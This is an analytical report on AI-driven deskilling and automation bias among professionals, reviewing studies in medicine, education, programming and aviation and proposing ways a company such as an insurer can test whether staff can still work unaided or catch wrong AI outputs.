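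The Norwegian result also leaves more room for skill loss than its headline suggests. For the experienced doctors, Pedersen and colleagues estimated that the odds of finding a polyp after the AI's removal were 0.93 times the odds before it arrived, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Starting from 28.3%, the bottom of that interval works out as follows:

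0.283 / 0.717 = 0.395

0.395 × 0.76 = 0.300

0.300 / 1.300 = 23%

The data are compatible with a fall from 28% to 23%, which is close to the fall in the Polish study. The Polish odds ratio was 0.69, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89. The two studies' intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a moderate decline in that range would fit both.

Among the less experienced Norwegians, an average of 17 months separated the first phase from the last. They would normally have improved in that time, which could hide a loss of skill. Three of the seven also performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, too few to tell much about any of those three.

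If the difference between the countries is real, timing may explain it. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using AI. A decline that fades like this looks more like reduced effort than lost skill. Although the Polish paper has "deskilling" in its title, its explanation is also mostly about effort: doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without it. Osmani doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months.

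Two other explanations are plausible. The AI didn't raise detection among the experienced Norwegians, some of whom may have disliked it or paid it little attention, and people who don't rely on an aid are less likely to lose skill by using it. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm. If AI made doctors worse only at spotting the smallest growths, the Polish team would find fewer adenomas but just as many advanced ones, and the Norwegian team would find no change, which is roughly what happened.

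In *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) grades the Polish finding as a "signal", the level for results from a single study or a design open to confounding. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) describes a better design, in which an organisation gives a tool to its teams in random order, so that at any moment some teams have used it for longer than others. Until someone runs such a study, the Polish finding gives employers a reason to test their own staff but is a poor basis for predicting the results. A one-day outage at the insurer would resemble the Polish situation, since the handlers would have used the system the day before, while a permanent withdrawal would be more like the Norwegian one.

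### Experiments on people learning a task

Randomised experiments avoid much of this problem because they assign access to AI at random. But most are short, and they mainly test whether people learn.

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, each lasting about 15 minutes. In each, a randomly chosen group worked through practice problems with an assistant based on GPT-5, which gave the answer to anyone who asked. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone was given three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

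| Experiment | People in the analysis | Solved unaided: AI group / no-AI group | Skipped: AI group / no-AI group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could reach three by asking it for the answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the AI group kept more of its weaker members. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone before anyone had access to the AI. The gap shrank from 17 points to six, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

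Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The few who didn't use the assistant did best, at 89%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it would probably have done well anyway, so the comparison may partly reflect differences in ability. The groups had scored about equally beforehand, but only on three easy problems.

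In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a package of Python code for writing programs that do several things at once. The engineers had up to 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, some with an AI assistant and some without, and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%. People with AI finished building the features about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The quiz gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why, and people who review AI output for a living need much the same ability.

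Anthropic, whose researchers ran the experiment and which sells AI coding tools, published a breakdown by how the programmers had used the assistant.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% |
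| Handed over the whole task | 4 | 39% |
| Began with a question or two and ended up handing everything over | 4 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% |

The top score comes from only two people, so it means little. The seven who asked the AI only about concepts are a better guide. They scored about as well as the programmers without AI, and on average only those who handed over the whole task were faster. But the seven also chose how they worked, so their results may not be due to their method.

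Firmer evidence that the kind of AI help matters has to come from experiments in which researchers assign the help. The October review *When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026) describes one with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor raised grades in maths practice by 48%, but in a later exam without AI these students did 17% worse than students who had never had the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely avoided the loss. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using AI later scored close to people who had worked without AI.

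Ease of access matters too. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for help more often when it was easier to get. Those who asked did worse once help was no longer available.

Some experiments found no harm, or a benefit. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants who had used AI did no worse on follow-up questions without it, and less educated participants did slightly better. The questions came straight afterwards and concerned the same problem, so the result shows that participants took something in, but not that they learned a skill. A study of surgical training, *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance in an ex vivo robot-assisted renal wound* (2026), is more encouraging. Trainees practised stitching while AI showed them the path an expert's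 instruments would take, but they still had to make every stitch themselves. They then outperformed the control group in tests without the guidance.

### Evidence from people's jobs

Riva and colleagues summarise a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, the workplace study that comes closest to a company's situation. AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. On a later task without AI, the gains were concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors showed no average gain. A partner who judged only by the drafts would have concluded that the juniors were learning the most. However, the experiment didn't show that AI had made anyone worse.

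An AI assistant helped 5,172 call-centre agents solve 15% more customer problems per hour on average, according to the same review. The agents kept part of this gain when the system went down. The assistant had learned from the best agents' conversations, so its suggestions may have served as training. This is evidence that doing a task with AI does not always make people worse at it.

The clearest case of experienced employees losing a skill involves older software. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated accounting system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This fits the delegation account well and covers a longer period than any study of generative AI has yet. But the study looked at one group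 of accountants, with no comparison group to show how much they would have forgotten anyway.

Longer studies of today's AI are rare. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one lasting several weeks. People did better while they had the AI, but their accuracy before each use did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new items right after use declined from week to week. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of a practice website for competitive programmers and linked them to the entry lists of contests that ban AI. The results are consistent with the idea that such contests admit people who use AI alongside practice and screen out those who use it in place of practice. The study is observational, so stronger programmers may have chosen to use AI differently.

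### How far the findings apply to a company

The fraction experiments are good evidence of reduced effort and missed practice, but almost no evidence of what three years of AI use will do to an experienced claims handler. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is too short to erode a skill that took years to build. The adults who used one had practised less than the other group that day, or were less willing to continue, but they hadn't forgotten fractions. Liu and colleagues warn that the effects may build up with daily use, which is plausible but untested, and people might also adapt.

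Jobs differ from laboratory tasks in ways that could make skill loss either smaller or larger. A claims handler can't skip a difficult claim without consequences, has a manager and a professional reputation, and may try much harder than an online participant paid a few dollars. But a handler with a target of 160 claims a day has a strong reason to accept the AI's answer and move on, and people who used AI that way had the worst results in both sets of experiments.

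Most of the studies also test a single skill with a clear right answer, such as finding a polyp or adding fractions. Judging a disputed insurance claim, by contrast, involves reading the policy, noticing what the customer left out, and knowing when to ask an engineer. This kind of judgment might fade more slowly than a narrow skill, because people use it throughout their work. It might also be harder to rebuild, because acquiring it takes years of varied cases. Of these experiments, the one on patent lawyers' drafting comes closest to testing it.

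A more reliable system could make skill harder to keep. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) sets out a model of workers who are less skilled than their AI. They learn by staying involved and taking over when it fails, and they lose skill by letting it run. Write *h* for how involved the worker stays, from 0 to 1, and π for the share of cases in which the AI fails. Leaving out factors common to both sides, learning is φ*h*π and erosion is γ(1 − *h*), where φ and γ are the speeds of learning and erosion. Skill holds steady when the two are equal:

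φ*h*π = γ(1 − *h*), so *h* = γ / (γ + φπ)

Suppose learning is ten times as fast as erosion. If the AI fails in 5% of cases, *h* has to be 1 / 1.5, or 67%. If it fails in 1%, *h* has to be 1 / 1.1, or 91%. People have fewer failures to learn from when the AI is better, so the employer has to work harder to keep them involved. These numbers depend on the equations' assumptions about how people learn.

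*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026), another modelling paper, treats lost skill as a switching cost. In the model, starting to use AI costs nothing, but going back requires relearning, which costs more the longer people have used AI. If that is right, it becomes more expensive every year for the insurer to leave its vendor, even if the contract stays the same.

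Companies can't tell from the data they already collect whether AI use is eroding their employees' skills. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) observes that controlled studies can measure learning only in small groups, while records of AI use at work cover huge numbers of people but don't show what they learn. At the insurer, the log would show four handlers clearing 160 claims a day even if none of them could still assess a claim alone.

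The skills that matter to a board are those the company needs to check the AI or carry on without it. Some other skills aren't worth keeping. For example, no customer suffers if the insurer's handlers forget how to look up a policy in a paper file.

### Fewer junior posts

A company can lose expertise if it stops hiring the people who would have become its experts, even if its current employees keep their skills. Juniors usually learn on routine work, such as simple claims or first drafts, and AI takes over this work most easily. Some of the investors EY interviewed feared this outcome.

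The loss would be slow to appear. Imagine a firm with 40 senior reviewers, of whom 10% leave each year. It replaces them with juniors who have finished five years of training. If it stops hiring juniors today, those already in training keep the number of seniors at 40 for five years. After that the number falls:

| End of year | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior reviewers | 40 | 36 | 32 | 29 | 21 |

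If the firm notices the first drop at the end of year six and immediately hires juniors, they won't qualify until the end of year eleven. By then, the firm will have about half its seniors left. It could hire experienced people from competitors in the meantime, unless those competitors had made the same decision.

Researchers have measured a decline in junior employment but disagree about its cause. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a Stanford analysis of payroll records. The analysis found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% in relative terms after generative AI spread, while employment of older workers in the same occupations was more stable. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that entry-level job postings in the United States were down 7.5% in May 2026 from a year earlier, while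 senior postings were up 14.7%. The largest group of applicants for entry-level jobs, 30%, had at least ten years' experience, so beginners face more competition for the posts that remain.

AI is only one possible cause of the fall in junior hiring. The European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-running skills mismatch. Jobs that AI can do also tend to be jobs that people can do from home, and employers may have become less keen to train beginners remotely. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) describes research by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI and falling junior hiring weakened once they accounted for home working. It also cites a study in which the link was no longer statistically significant after accounting for home working and the recession.

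Employers' expectations about hiring are even weaker evidence. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, managers predicted that AI would reduce their hiring of both junior and experienced staff over the next two years. They were less willing to use AI in place of an extra junior when the tasks were complex, by about half a point on a five-point scale. *The Capability Transfer* reports that American employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates than the year before. The same survey had pointed to a 2.4% fall the previous autumn. Because these plans changed so much in a few months, they are a poor guide to the next decade.

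None of these figures measures skill. A smaller group of juniors could still supply enough experts if each learned faster, and AI might help with that. A new analyst with a good AI assistant can immediately get explanations and worked examples that colleagues used to pass on over months. The call-centre agents seem to have learned this way, but the junior patent lawyers, on average, didn't.

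## How to measure skill loss inside a company

The insurer needs to test only the skills its handlers need to run the fallback or recognise a wrong recommendation. To find them, a manager can break a claim into tasks and ask whether handlers would need to know how to do each one for either purpose.

| Task | Would staff do it if the system stopped? | Do reviewers need it to judge the AI? | Test it? |
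|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in the customer's details | Yes, but anyone can | No | No |
| Pricing a standard repair | Yes, from a price list | Rarely | No, but keep the list up to date |
| Working out what caused water damage | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recognising a forged receipt | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Skills often matter for both reasons. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers (the staff who carry out ultrasound scans), the ability to work without AI lets sonographers notice its errors and keeps a department running when the tool is unavailable. The review found no direct evidence that sonographers are losing this ability.

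### When a company can let a skill go

If AI does a task better than people, paying to keep the human skill may be a waste. Breast screening offers some of the strongest evidence for this view. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. The AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each scan a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it.

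Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were slightly rarer with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76), but the difference could be due to chance. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises a different trial, in which AI without a radiologist found 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04).

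These results would make it hard for a hospital to justify having two radiologists read every scan just to keep them in practice. But the Swedish trial doesn't show that radiologists no longer need the skill. At least one radiologist still read every scan, and the trial measured how well they did with the AI but didn't test how well they could read scans without it by the end.

The answer also depends on what happens when the AI fails. A screening programme can postpone appointments during a short outage, so it may need only a modest fallback. It would still need some people who could tell if the AI began to miss one kind of tumour after a software update. A company that wants to let a skill go should be able to name those people and should have evidence that the AI does better on the company's own cases, but the insurer can't name such people and has no such evidence.

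### Baselines and AI-free work

A baseline measures how well staff perform unaided before the company switches the AI on. The insurer could have picked 60 closed claims for which an engineer's report or an appeal had established the right answer, and removed the decisions from the files. Each of its thirteen handlers would then have decided all 60 alone. At twelve minutes a claim, this would have taken each handler twelve hours, or 156 hours in total. The insurer would have kept each handler's answers and times for later comparison.

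The insurer didn't do this in time, but it can partly make up for it by randomly selecting 200 claims decided in the year before the system arrived and having experienced people decide them again from scratch. This takes about 40 hours. The reviewers should be retired or outside handlers, because the insurer's current handlers may have lost the skill it wants to measure. The review gives an error rate for the old workforce, though not for any one handler, and old files may leave out what a handler learned by phone.

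After the rollout, the company can keep some live work free of AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* proposes repeatedly measuring workers' skill on such tasks, so the employer can compare changes in skill with how involved workers have been in their AI-assisted work. At the insurer, the software could pick 2% of claims at random (200 a month) and hide its recommendation until the handler has decided. Each of these claims takes twelve minutes instead of three, which adds 30 hours a month across the team.

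When the handler and the hidden recommendation differ, a second handler reviews the claim before the letter goes out. This protects the customer and finds most of the errors. It won't find claims that the handler and the system both got wrong, so someone should also recheck a sample of the claims they agreed on.

Whole days without AI are simpler to arrange and give people more practice, but a manager can save easy claims for those days. They are also harder to justify where the AI clearly helps. A hospital that switched off a system like the Swedish one for a day a month would probably miss some cancers it could have found.

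Real outages give a company samples of work done without AI, with no extra effort, but the results are hard to interpret. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that a difficult batch of work can cause both the outage and the poor performance during it.

### Tests with known answers

The company can also test staff on simulated or past cases whose answers it already knows. Staff work with the AI off, whereas in a seeded error test they see the AI's recommendations, some of which are wrong. Britain's national programme for diabetic eye screening already tests its image graders regularly. *Flight rules for clinical AI* calls it one of the few programmes to do so, and says medicine has been much keener to benchmark algorithms than clinicians.

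A set of 40 difficult claims takes each handler a day or two. Building the set and replacing claims that have become familiar is probably more work in the long run.

People try harder when they know they are being tested. This makes a test worse at predicting normal work, but it helps to separate effort from skill. If a claims handler scores well on the test but does badly on live claims of similar difficulty without AI, the handler probably still has the skill but isn't using it. A handler who does badly on both has probably lost the skill or never had it, and an earlier test score would show which.

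### A rehearsed withdrawal, and a list of names

Rehearsing an exit from a provider shows how much work a team can finish without the system. If the rehearsal lasts a week, it can also show whether people recover their skills. The insurer takes the system away from one handler for five days and records the handler's speed and errors each day. A handler who is just out of practice may be close to the old speed by Friday, but one who has never assessed a claim from scratch won't be.

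In those five days the handler can decide at most 200 claims, compared with 800 using the system. Colleagues who still have the AI need a combined total of nearly four working days to clear the other 600. The insurer should choose the handler by lot, because a manager would be tempted to pick the best one. The insurer learns little about the other three handlers from one person's week, so it has to repeat the exercise until everyone has had a turn. Everyone also knows that the system is coming back, which they would not know in a real withdrawal.

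Finally, the company can keep a list of who could still do each critical task unaided, with the date each person last did so and their latest test score. Suppose that during an outage the insurer would first handle claims from customers who can't live in their homes, about 1,500 a month. One handler working unaided can decide 800 a month, so the insurer needs two, or three to allow for holidays and illness.

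The list takes a few hours a quarter to maintain and is useless if managers fill it in from job titles. Each entry should expire, as American pilots' permission to fly does. They can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone by sight, but after six months they can no longer fly on instruments, which takes more mental work.

### What happened when airlines encouraged manual flying

Skill loss has been a problem for airlines for decades, because autopilots do most of the flying but pilots have to take over when the automation fails. In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to give their pilots more chances to fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards Associated With Increased Use of Flight Deck Automation* (2016), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA had not determined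 whether airlines had increased manual flying.

Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis existed to confirm it. Auditors visited nine airlines and found that two had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. A pilot who examined others for the FAA told the auditors that most switched on the autopilot as soon as they could during a graded flight, to reduce the chance of a mistake. A company that lets staff use AI in its skills test will likewise fail to measure how well they work without it.

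The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) told airlines to assess manual flying in training and encourage it on ordinary flights. It advised them not to set quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supported the number. No one has such evidence for claims handlers either, so the 2% of claims above is a guess that the insurer should adjust as results come in.

The FAA warned in its later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), that many exercises pilots have to fly by hand are so familiar that they may not measure the underlying skill. It suggested adding unexpected exercises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual automated guidance. Both this guidance and the earlier document are advisory, but FAA rules require airlines to train pilots in certain manoeuvres by hand.

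European regulators are more wary of letting pilots practise manual flying with passengers on board. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise, and to use flight data to check whether precision suffers. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever they can below a certain height.

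The best evidence on which skills fade comes from a flight simulator. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots who had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who seldom practised. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, and only one pilot completed that part without a significant error.

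The researchers also disabled the warnings that signal an instrument fault and made the altimeter misread. All 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other instruments, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors. The study is small and has no earlier scores for the same pilots, so it can't prove that automation caused the weaknesses, but it suggests that a company should test diagnosis and judgment before routine steps. The insurer would therefore give handlers a claim with contradictory documents rather than time how fast they fill in a form.

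Measurement can also discourage people from practising. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), a trade press report, covers a survey of just over 20 airlines. Of these, 30% admitted they knew little about their pilots' manual proficiency. According to comments in the survey, pilots avoided flying by hand because they feared the monitoring system would flag them. An employer that uses test scores to decide discipline or pay should expect staff to avoid practice for similar reasons. It would do better to use the scores only for training, unless someone is too unsafe to stay in the job.

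### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its doctors' unaided detection rate has fallen as far as it did in the Polish colonoscopy study, from 28.4% to 22.4%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. It also wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size, which statisticians call 80% power. The number of cases it needs in each period is

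*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% and 0.84 from the 80%. The square bracket reflects how much the results vary by chance. With the Polish figures:

7.84 × (0.203 + 0.174) / 0.06² ≈ 820

The clinic needs about 820 AI-free cases before the rollout and 820 after it. The Polish team had fewer in both periods. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large, to 25.4%, would take about 3,400 cases in each period.

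A small clinic might have 200 AI-free cases in each period, which would give it about a 28% chance of detecting the fall. With so few cases, the observed fall has to reach about 8.5 points to be statistically significant, so any significant fall the clinic finds will be larger than the real one.

These numbers assume that every case is independent, but cases decided by one person tend to resemble each other, since a careful doctor is careful all week. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by

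1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of cases per person and ρ is the share of the variation in results that comes from who did the work. If 20 people handle 41 cases each and ρ is 0.02, the multiplier is 1 + 40 × 0.02 = 1.8, and 820 cases become about 1,480. The company would need 36 people to supply them at 41 each. If it asked the same 20 people for more cases instead, it would need about 4,500 in each period, because further cases from one person add less and less.

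This correction matters most when different people do the work in the two periods. If the same people do it in both periods, the steady differences between them cancel out and the multiplier shrinks. A small correction is still needed because some people change more than others.

The insurer handles many claims, but errors are rare, so it needs a large sample to detect a change. If its handlers' unaided error rate rose from 5% to 8%, it would need about 1,050 AI-free claims from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 200 AI-free claims a month, collecting them would take more than five months per period.

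A test needs far fewer claims if they are difficult and the same handlers decide them on both occasions. Most simple claims show little about skill because almost everyone gets them right, with or without it. And when a handler decides the same claim twice, the claim's difficulty can't explain a change in the answer.

Only the answers that change matter in such a test. Suppose that over a year handlers go from right to wrong on 20% of the hard claims and from wrong to right on 8%. Their score might drop from 70% to 58%. The number of pairs needed is roughly

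7.84 × (0.20 + 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08)² ≈ 152

The paired test needs about 150 claims, or 38 from each of four handlers. At 20 minutes a claim, it takes each handler about a day and a half. Two separate samples of hard claims would need about 250 claims in each period to detect the same fall.

Handlers may remember some claims after a year, especially the strange ones. The insurer can instead build two sets of similar difficulty and start each half of the team on a different set, but it then loses part of the benefit of pairing. It also can't use results on hard claims to estimate how many of its 10,000 ordinary claims would go wrong, and it can't show that AI caused a decline without a comparison group.

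Tests of people's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones are just as imprecise. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* uses a score that is zero for pure guessing. One test with 100 wrong cases and 100 right ones measures the score with a precision of only about 0.8, more than twice the decline of 0.37 per period in the paper's illustration. To detect a decline that small, an employer would have to use many more cases, repeat the test or pool several teams. A company with offices in six cities should therefore run the same test in all six, rather than let each office design its own, so that it can pool the results.

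### Why confidence surveys and training records are poor substitutes

Asking staff whether they could still do the job is much cheaper, but people are bad at judging this, as the auditors' report on pilots illustrates. In a 2010 study of 30 experienced American airline pilots, 80% said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Their average scores on different manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, where a 4 met the FAA's standard.

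In the simulator study, reported practice did not predict performance either. Pilots who said their airline's training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings handled the three instrument faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that the training may have covered only a few familiar faults.

Staff also have reasons to give a reassuring answer. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) notes that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed, and often play it down because admitting it looks bad. The researchers instead asked about efforts to maintain skills, which is easier to answer but still relies on self-reporting. A handler who has just seen nine colleagues leave has an even stronger reason to sound confident.

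A survey is more believable when it shows skill loss than when it shows none. IATA, the airlines' trade association, concluded from a survey of pilots that a significant number had lost some of their manual handling skill, according to RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory for the Americas. If several handlers say water-damage claims feel harder than they used to, the insurer should put more of those claims in its next test.

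Training-completion rates have a simpler flaw, which is that they only record attendance. If all four handlers sit through a two-hour refresher, the rate is 100% whether or not any of them can assess a claim afterwards. Much of the advice to boards recommends only indicators like this. In its memorandum on how boards can lead, for instance, EY recommends setting targets for developing, retaining and promoting junior staff, and tying executives' pay to measures such as engagement scores in teams that mix people and AI agents. A company may want those figures for other reasons, but all of them could rise while unaided accuracy fell.

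### Which figures the board should get

Three figures are enough for each critical task. The table shows what the insurer's board might see after its second yearly test.

| Figure | Example | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy on hard claims, compared with the baseline | 58%, down from 70%; the fall is 12 points, give or take 8 | Yearly, and after a large staff cut |
| People who have passed an unaided test in the past year, against the number needed | 2, against 3 needed | Quarterly |
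| Output and errors in the latest rehearsed withdrawal | 24% of normal volume, with 9% of decisions wrong | Yearly, with the date |

The board paper should state the margin of error, because without it directors will react to noise. The accuracy test is yearly because skill probably changes little in three months, and a quarterly score from four people would vary by chance. Scores for individual handlers shouldn't go to the board, because one person's result on 38 claims can be off by about 15 points either way.

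The number of qualified people can drop overnight when someone resigns, so it makes a good escalation trigger. If it falls below the number needed, management tells the board straight away rather than at the next meeting. A poor accuracy score calls for a second test on fresh claims within a month or so. If that score is also poor, the board can ask for more AI-free work, more training or more claims handlers. Internal audit should choose the claims and the dates.

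## Why reviewers accept wrong AI outputs and how to test them

A handler can pass every test of unaided skill and still approve a wrong recommendation. Automation bias affects even people who could spot the error themselves, because they see the system's answer before forming their own, and agreeing is less work than checking.

### How automation bias develops

Suppose an experienced handler starts using the insurer's system and at first checks every claim in full. The system is right 19 times out of 20, so most of the checking changes nothing. The handler begins to read the recommendation first and look in the file for reasons to agree with it, and after some months reads only the recommendation and the summary. Customers who receive wrong decisions complain to another department or don't complain at all, so the handler never learns that the shorter check missed anything.

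This habit produces both forms of automation bias. Handlers make *errors of commission* when they act on wrong advice, and *errors of omission* when they miss something the system didn't flag. Omissions are harder to trace afterwards because the log contains no wrong advice that the handler followed.

Even reviewers who are good at spotting bad advice can often miss what an AI leaves out. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), experts labelled findings in medical text, some with the help of automated suggestions. The experts corrected many of the wrong suggestions, but they were less likely to look for findings the system had left out. Everyone who worked without suggestions labelled a blood clot in the heart's right ventricle, but only 46% of those with suggestions did.

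As an AI system improves, each remaining error becomes harder to catch. A handler who reviews 160 claims a day sees about eight wrong recommendations if the system is right 95% of the time. If it is right 99.9% of the time, the handler sees about one every six working days and has little reason to expect it on any given day. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they should, and argues that severe failures may be too rare to correct people's trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites supporting evidence from a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied.

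A more accurate system is usually still safer, because fewer errors reach customers even if reviewers catch almost none of them. The danger is that the company keeps treating the reviewers as a safeguard and learns that they aren't one only after an update makes the system worse.

### What happens when researchers plant errors

Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results show that long experience gives only partial protection.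 They don't predict error rates in practice, because no hospital would keep a product that was wrong in 12 cases out of 40.

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues have run two randomised trials with doctors trained in using AI. The 2025 trial, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, involved 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

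Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' top choice was the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

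The average gap of 11.6 points understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases in the error group had sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three, where the error group's average score must have been about 62%. The trial shows that 20 hours of training was not enough to stop wrong recommendations from lowering doctors' scores. It doesn't show that the course was useless, since everyone had taken it, or that the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT, since there was no group without AI.

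Supporting evidence makes wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with AI, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the AI's answer came with a citation that supported it, doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. The doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so those who already believed the AI may have been more likely to decide that it did. Still, a handler should be careful with a recommendation that quotes a clause of the policy, since the clause may be real but irrelevant to the claim.

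The largest of these experiments, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), asked 2,784 ordinary people to do an office task, checking greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites this experiment in its passage on automation bias.

How many errors people caught depended heavily on the type of error:

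| Planted error | Share of answers in which people caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt number, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | 77% |
| Figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

Participants could spot a wrong digit by comparing two numbers, but they had to understand the task to notice a broken definition. They also rejected correct output. Only 21% accepted a figure that was correct for a technical reason few of them knew. Similarly, a claims handler who has never assessed a claim from scratch would probably notice a wrong date on an invoice more easily than a wrong account of how water got into the wall.

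People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but also rejected more correct answers. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate 10% had no clear effect, though a larger one might have. Beck and colleagues also varied whether the first three answers were all correct or all wrong, which made no difference to how people treated the rest. Three answers may be too few to build or destroy trust, or participants may have judged each answer separately.

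### Evidence that the bias is weaker in real work

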